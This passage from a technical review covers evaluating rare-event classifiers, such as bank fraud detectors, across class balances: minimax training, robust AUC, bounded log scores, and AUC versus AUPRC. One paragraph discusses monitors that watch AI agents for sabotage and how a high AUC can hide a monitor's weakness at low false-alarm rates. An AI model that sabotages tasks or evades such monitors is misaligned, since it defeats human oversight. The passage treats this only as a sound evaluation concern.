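The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it reports each network's best result on the test data. Its tests also involve many classes. In an earlier two-class comparison on pneumonia alone, three of its authors found only a small difference between the methods. A bank separating fraudulent from honest payments should therefore expect little improvement, but it also has no reason to prefer weighted training.

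### Training for the worst balance

Minimax training chooses the model whose worst loss over a range of class balances is smallest. Let L₁(f) and L₀(f) be the average log loss of model f on positives and negatives. If the balance could be anywhere from a to b, the objective is

min over f, max over π between a and b, of πL₁(f) + (1 − π)L₀(f).

For a fixed model, this loss is linear in π, so it is highest at one end of the range. Training can shift weight toward whichever end currently has the higher loss. This amounts to class weighting with weights that adapt during training.

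In the previous section's example of low-, medium- and high-risk payments, the bank might know only that the share of fraud will be either 10% or 50%.

| Forecasts | Log loss at 10% fraud | Log loss at 50% fraud | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for 10% fraud | 0.248 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Correct for 28% fraud | 0.319 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Correct for 50% fraud | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Corrected once the balance is known | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

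The minimax choice is the set of forecasts for 50% fraud. But if the share of fraud is actually 10%, these forecasts do worse than giving every payment a 10% probability of fraud, which has a log loss of 0.325. Minimax regret, a less pessimistic rule, minimizes the largest gap between a model's loss and the best model's loss at the same balance. The result is the set of forecasts for about 28% fraud, which are within 0.072 of the best loss at both balances.

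All four rows rank the payments identically, with an AUC of 0.825. In general, minimax training gives a flexible model the correct probabilities for the balance in the range where even the best model has the highest loss. When positives are rare, this is usually the upper end of the range. If the bank expects between 0.05% and 0.5% fraud, the model gives the probabilities for 0.5%.

Prior correction does at least as well whenever the bank can find out the class balance later. Minimax training makes more sense for forecasts that nobody can update, such as a printed risk chart. Like any change of class weights, it can also change how a restricted model ranks cases.

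Training for the worst case in a set of populations is called distributionally robust optimization. Zhang and colleagues applied it to label shift in 2021, but most work that combines it with AUC deals with other kinds of distribution shift.

### Robust versions of AUC

*A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (Ma and Lejeune, 2020) presents DR-AUC, a method designed for small training sets that may not represent the population well. DR-AUC trains a linear score to minimize pairwise hinge loss under the worst distribution of positive–negative pairs within a set distance of the distribution of training pairs. The distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, that turns one into the other.

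One version of DR-AUC can only change how much each existing pair counts. This could help if a difficult subgroup, such as mild cases of a disease, becomes somewhat more common. The other version can also change the features of the pairs. In Ma and Lejeune's experiments, DR-AUC improved the worst results on new data for most of the data sets.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, extended the idea to neural networks and individual examples. At each training step, the program alters the examples in a batch to increase the AUC loss, with a penalty for large changes, and then updates the network on the altered examples. They tested it on corrupted images.

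The first version had a weakness when positives were rare. Suppose one positive has a feature value of 0.99 and 99 negatives have a value of 0.01. Moving all 100 cases to 0.0198 makes them impossible to rank, yet the average squared change is only 0.0095. (The paper gives 0.0097 because it leaves out a square.) Nearly all the squared change comes from the one positive, which now looks like a negative but keeps its label. A second version limits the change in each class separately.

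Both methods are for small changes in the features, such as blurred scans or thieves slightly altering their payments. They don't guard against a change in class balance, and don't need to, because label shift doesn't affect AUC. Their scores still need calibration, and calibration on old data may fail once the features have changed.

### One model for many losses

Instead of settling on one loss, Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024), in *Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability*, train a network on a whole family of them. For each batch, the program draws a random setting λ, uses it in the loss L, and also gives it to the network as an input. The objective is

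min over θ of E over λ, x and y of L(y, f(x, θ, λ), λ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. After training, the user can try different values of λ without training again.

One of the losses they used, VS loss, has a setting τ that adjusts for class balance. With its other setting at zero, VS loss is ordinary log loss applied to s − τ log β, where s is the network's score and β is the number of negatives per positive in training. The best score is therefore the true log odds plus τ log β, which gives probabilities for the training balance at τ = 0 and for equal classes at τ = 1. Changing τ after training has much the same effect as prior correction, which probably explains why lower values of τ improved the Brier score in their skin cancer test.

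Focal loss, another of their losses, isn't proper. It multiplies the log loss of each case by (1 − p)^φ, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so that easy cases count for less. With φ = 2 and equal class weights, the forecast that minimizes the expected loss for a case with a true probability of 10% is about 31%. The forecasts still put the cases in the right order, but the bank would have to recalibrate them.

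On skin cancer images with 200 harmless cases for each melanoma, training over many settings raised AUC from 0.884 to 0.911 with VS loss and from 0.891 to 0.902 with focal loss. With 10 harmless cases for each melanoma, it made no difference. Lieberman and colleagues reported the best of 16 ordinary VS models but the best of 320 combinations of model and setting for the new method, which favored the new method, so some of the gain may be luck.

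### Adding an AUC term to log loss

A model can also train on log loss and a pairwise loss together. If the model turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the combined objective is

log loss + c × (1 / (n₁ n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢ − tⱼ),

where c sets the importance of ranking and φ is one of the pairwise losses described earlier.

Whether this sum stays proper depends on φ. With the pairwise logistic loss, the true log odds minimize both terms. No other scores minimize the first term, so with unlimited data and a flexible model, only the true probabilities minimize the sum.

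This property does not hold for squared loss, because its best scores are much closer together than the true log odds. For the three kinds of payment in a balanced population, with c = 1, the sum is lowest when high-risk payments get a probability of 64% and low-risk payments 36%, but the true values are 86% and 14%. Squared hinge loss has the same problem, so a model trained on either combination needs calibration.

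Even a proper combined loss gives probabilities only for the training class balance, because its log loss term depends on that balance. There is also little evidence that combining losses improves the ranking. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a combined loss had a slightly lower AUC than plain logistic regression on both the hospital data and the text collection.

### Choosing a loss

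Every row of the table except the last assumes label shift. Only one of those rows is needed for ranking, because the best ranking is the same at every class balance.

| Class balance in use | What the user needs | Training loss | How to read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known later | Probabilities | Log loss, then calibration | As probabilities, after prior correction |
| Known later, bounded or unknown | A ranking | Log loss, or a pairwise loss if it ranks held-out cases better | As an order only, unless calibrated |
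| Bounded, with forecasts that nobody can update | Probabilities | Minimax log loss, or minimax regret to avoid excessive pessimism | As probabilities for one balance in the range |
| Unknown, but unlabeled cases are available | Probabilities | Log loss, then calibration and an estimate of the balance | As probabilities, if the estimate is sound |
| Unknown, with no data from the new population | Probabilities | Log loss, then calibration | As likelihood ratios, which each user combines with their own prior odds |
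| Any, with small changes in the features too | A ranking | DR-AUC or DRAUC | As an order only |

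## Testing a classifier across the class balances it may meet

Whichever loss the bank trains on, it should test before launch how the detector performs at the fraud rates it may meet. Under label shift, the bank can reweight one set of held-out payments to match each rate, so it doesn't need a new data set for each one.

### A test procedure

1. Set the lowest and highest plausible fraud rates, a and b. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* suggests asking domain experts or using earlier estimates. Space the test balances evenly in log odds, so that one in 1,000 is about halfway between one in 100 and one in 10,000.
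2. Decide how bad a missed fraud is compared with a false alarm. This fixes the probability at which the bank should raise an alarm.
3. Take labeled payments that played no part in training or calibration. If a share π₀ of them are frauds, test the balance π by giving each fraud a weight of π/π₀ and each honest payment a weight of (1 − π)/(1 − π₀).
4. Apply prior correction to move every probability to the balance π.
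5. Report AUC once, because it is the same at every balance. At each balance, compare the forecasts with the weighted share of frauds, and compare the cost of the detector's mistakes with the cost of having no detector.
6. Resample the payments within each class and repeat the calculation to get confidence intervals.

For example, suppose the bank tests two models on 1,000 held-out frauds and 1,000 held-out honest payments. Both models sort payments into the low-, medium- and high-risk kinds used earlier. At a 50:50 balance, the calibrated model gives these kinds fraud probabilities of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86, and the overconfident model gives 0.005, 0.50 and 0.995. For simplicity, a missed fraud and a false alarm each count as one error, so the bank raises an alarm at a probability of 0.50.

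| | 1% fraud | 10% fraud | 50% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, both models | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Average forecast, calibrated model | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Average forecast, overconfident model | 7% | 17% | 50% |
| Errors per 1,000 payments, calibrated model | 10 | 100 | 250 |
| Errors per 1,000 payments, overconfident model | 103 | 130 | 250 |
| Errors per 1,000 payments, no detector | 10 | 100 | 500 |

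On balanced data the two models have the same AUC, the same average forecast and the same number of errors. A calibration plot would show that the overconfident model's probabilities are too extreme, but not how many errors they would cause in live traffic. At 1% fraud, the overconfident model makes ten times as many errors as there would be with no detector. The calibrated model raises no alarms at 1% or 10% fraud, so it does no better or worse there than having no detector. It would be more useful if missing a fraud were worse than raising a false alarm.

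At 1% fraud, each honest payment in this test counts 99 times as much as each fraud, so a few false alarms can change the result. As with calibration, the bank therefore needs far more than 1,000 honest payments. Reweighting also can't simulate new kinds of fraud.

### What a high AUC hides when positives are rare

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and one case in 10,000 is positive. In a million cases, it catches 95 of the 100 positives and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.19% of its alarms are correct.

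The same detector can have an excellent AUC. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance, these two rates put the class averages 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(3.29/√2), or about 0.99.

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the alarms correct, but the user can't work out from AUC how many positives the detector would still catch. The table compares this detector, C, with a detector D that has the same AUC. D's scores are also normally distributed, but the standard deviation for positives is half that for negatives.

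| False positive rate | Positives C catches | C's alarms that are right | Positives D catches | D's alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.19% | 97% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.8% | 71% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 5% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 25% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, D looks slightly better than C. At 0.01%, D catches 1.3% of positives while C catches 33%. When positives are this rare, testers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, chosen according to how many alarms people can check. If investigators can check about 100 of a million mostly negative cases, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.01%.

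Posts on AI safety forums have proposed the same measure for detectors of misbehavior in AI models. Such a detector might read everything an AI agent does and alert a person when the agent seems to be sabotaging its task. Nearly all actions are harmless. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 could perform like C or like D, and only C would be of much use if people could review only 100 of every million actions.

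This measure requires a lot of data. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 negatives contains about one false alarm, far too few to set a threshold. A million negatives would contain about 100, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. If testers of a classifier for AI misbehavior also stage the positives because real cases are scarce, the true positive rate may not carry over to real misbehavior, which could look quite different.

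### How a proper scoring rule averages decision losses

A true positive rate at one false positive rate describes one threshold. If the bank doesn't know which threshold it will need, it can average the losses over many thresholds, as proper scoring rules do.

Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The best rule is to raise an alarm when the probability of fraud is at least c. Now take an honest payment with a forecast of p. It causes a false alarm for every c up to p, so its total loss over all values of c is

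∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

A fraud with the same forecast is missed for every c above p, and its total loss is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

Doubling these gives the Brier score, which is therefore twice the average decision loss when every c is equally likely.

Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). The total is ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) = −log(1 − p) for an honest payment and ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −log p for a fraud. This weighting is uniform over the log odds of c.

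Class balance and costs move the best threshold in the same way, so the same integrals can average over class balances instead of costs. With equal costs, log loss adds up the error rate over all class balances, spaced evenly in log odds. This range has no limits, and a balance of one positive in a billion gets as much weight as one in a thousand. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* therefore restricts the average to balances between a and b.

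### Deriving the bounded log score

Let h be a payment's fraud probability at a 50:50 balance, and let the two kinds of error cost the same.

1. As in the earlier proof about AUC, the best threshold at the balance π is t = 1 − π on the 50:50 scale. As π rises from a to b, t falls from 1 − a to 1 − b.
2. Let FNR(t) be the share of frauds that score below t and FPR(t) the share of honest payments that score at or above it. Frauds make up 1 − t of the population, so the error rate is (1 − t) FNR(t) + t FPR(t).
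3. Spacing the balances evenly in log odds gives each small interval dt a weight of dt/(t(1 − t)). The weights add up to W = log(b/(1 − b)) − log(a/(1 − a)). The average error rate is therefore

(1/W) ∫ [FNR(t)/t + FPR(t)/(1 − t)] dt, with t running from 1 − b to 1 − a.

4. Now work out what each payment adds to the integral. A fraud is an error only at thresholds above h, so it adds ∫ dt/t from h to 1 − a, which is log((1 − a)/h). An honest payment is an error only at thresholds up to h, so it adds ∫ dt/(1 − t) from 1 − b to h, which is log(b/(1 − h)).
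5. If h lies outside the range from 1 − b to 1 − a, replace it with the nearer end. Call the result h*. This is called clipping.

The average error rate is then

(1/W) × [average of log((1 − a)/h*) over frauds + average of log(b/(1 − h*)) over honest payments].

Apart from the constants, this is log loss on clipped probabilities with the classes weighted equally. Subtracting the result from one gives the average accuracy, which is the bounded log score for equal costs. Because each payment contributes separately, the bank can get confidence intervals by resampling the contributions, without recalculating anything at each balance.

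For the calibrated model in the example, with balances from 1% to 50%, W is 4.60. The average over frauds is 0.360 and the average over honest payments is 0.125, so the average error rate is 10.6%. The overconfident model's average error rate is 14.5%, compared with 14.9% for a bank that never raises an alarm. Overconfidence therefore removes almost all of the model's value, even though its AUC is still 0.825.

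If a miss costs (1 − c)/c times as much as a false alarm, the calculation needs two changes. The first is to multiply every payment's odds by (1 − c)/c before clipping. The second is to multiply the average over honest payments by c/(1 − c). The result is the average loss, measured in missed frauds per payment. The paper states its version in terms of benefits instead of losses, and its main formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a perfect classifier an average accuracy of 2 when costs are equal.

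### Hospital deaths in two groups of patients

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* applies the score to predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients in a public sample of the eICU database. The predictions come from APACHE IV, a standard severity score. Both AUC and accuracy were higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, which suggests that the model worked better for African American patients.

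The analysis then averaged accuracy over the range between the two groups' death rates. On this measure, the model did worse for African American patients. Its higher ordinary accuracy for them came entirely from the difference in death rates. Accuracy depends heavily on the class balance, because when few patients die, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that everyone survives.

Recalibrating the model separately for each group and recalculating average accuracy shows why AUC favored African American patients. The accuracy gap that remains after recalibration reflects the difference in how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive, and the rest of the original gap is due to calibration. The model separated African American patients better, as AUC indicated, but it was badly calibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients.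 Poor calibration lowered average accuracy for African American patients more than better separation raised it.

AUC and a separate calibration measure would have shown that each group had an advantage, but not which advantage was larger. The bounded score measures both advantages in units of accuracy, which made them directly comparable.

The example shows how AUC can mislead, but it isn't evidence that APACHE IV is worse for African American patients. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the public sample contains few deaths among African American patients. The gap between the groups is well within the 95% confidence interval. On the full database, the model is about equally good for both groups, and most of the difference in its clinical usefulness comes from their different death rates.

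### When the costs are uncertain

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers and Abigail Schiff consider a fixed class balance with uncertain costs. They respond to Assel and colleagues, who objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might act at a cancer risk of 5% or 20%, but would never wait for 90%.

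Flores and colleagues agree that those thresholds shouldn't count, but they keep the average and limit it to a plausible range. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between u and v, the average loss is

[Brier score of the clipped forecasts − Brier score of the clipped outcomes] / (2(v − u)),

where clipping moves every forecast and every outcome (0 or 1) into the range from u to v. Their theorem omits the 2, although their proof includes it. They also give a bounded log loss, but the signs in its formula are reversed, so anyone who programs it should check that better models get lower losses. When they repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score ranked the tests much as a standard clinical measure did at a 5% threshold.

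Flores and colleagues' main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Recommendations differ on whether to start it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, one of them adjusted for a 2% threshold. The table gives AUC and three losses. The bounded loss covers thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

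| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss, but its loss is about a fifth lower than the others' at the thresholds doctors might use. Its probabilities would be a poor guide to any decision outside that range. Choosing by AUC would have led to the logistic regression with breast density instead.

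Flores and colleagues prove that their bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, because clipping makes all forecasts above the range count the same, and all forecasts below it count the same. With a range of 1.66% to 3%, a model could forecast 4% or 90% for a woman whose true risk is 10% and get the same score. The bounded scores are therefore better for choosing between models than for training one whose probabilities people will use for other purposes.

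Few papers report a proper scoring rule. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers on binary classifiers, 56% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61% at FAccT (fairness) reported accuracy, while 79% at CHIL (health) reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. A language model can misread papers, but occasional mistakes would not explain gaps this large.

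Flores and colleagues argue that AUC doesn't match how people use most classifiers. They say it suits a user who can act on only a fixed number of cases but doesn't yet know how many, while accuracy suits independent decisions with equal costs. Proper scoring rules suit independent decisions with uncertain costs, which they consider the most common situation. A bank that can block any number of payments is in this last situation, but a team that can investigate only 100 a day is not.

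### The area under the precision–recall curve

When positives are rare, many researchers recommend replacing AUC with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the true positive rate. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC.

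They compare the two measures by setting the threshold at the score of each positive in turn. If FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t and A(t) is the share of all cases that set off an alarm, then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t), and

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/A(t).

Dividing by A(t) makes false positives count more at high thresholds, where there are few alarms. Swapping two neighboring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

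Suppose a model ranks four cases, from highest score to lowest, as negative, positive, negative, positive. Its AUC is 1/4. Swapping the top two cases raises AUC to 1/2, and so does swapping the bottom two. AUPRC, calculated as the mean of the precision at each positive, starts at 0.50. Swapping the top two raises it to 0.75, but swapping the bottom two raises it only to 0.58.

Whether this is an advantage depends on what the scores are for. McDermott and colleagues think AUPRC suits a laboratory that can test only the most promising drug candidates. They think it's a poor choice for cancer screening, where a missed case is very harmful and the cases most likely to be missed have low scores.

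They also warn that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are more common. Members of such a group usually fill the top of the list, where improvements raise AUPRC the most. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, selecting changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In one version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUC improved both groups about equally.

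The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained XGBoost models on four public data sets and compared groups by sex and by race. AUPRC tended to favor the group with the higher rate of positives when the groups' rates were far apart, but the results were mixed when the rates were similar. The effect grew with the difference in rates (rank correlation 0.71, p = 0.047), but that test used only eight comparisons.

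For the bank, AUPRC reflects the low precision that AUC does not, and it emphasizes the highest-scoring payments, which matter when investigators can check only a few. But AUPRC depends on the class balance. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 in live traffic, so the bank would have to reweight its test data to each balance before comparing models. Like AUC, AUPRC uses only the order of the scores, so the calibrated and overconfident models in the example would have equal AUPRCs at any given balance.
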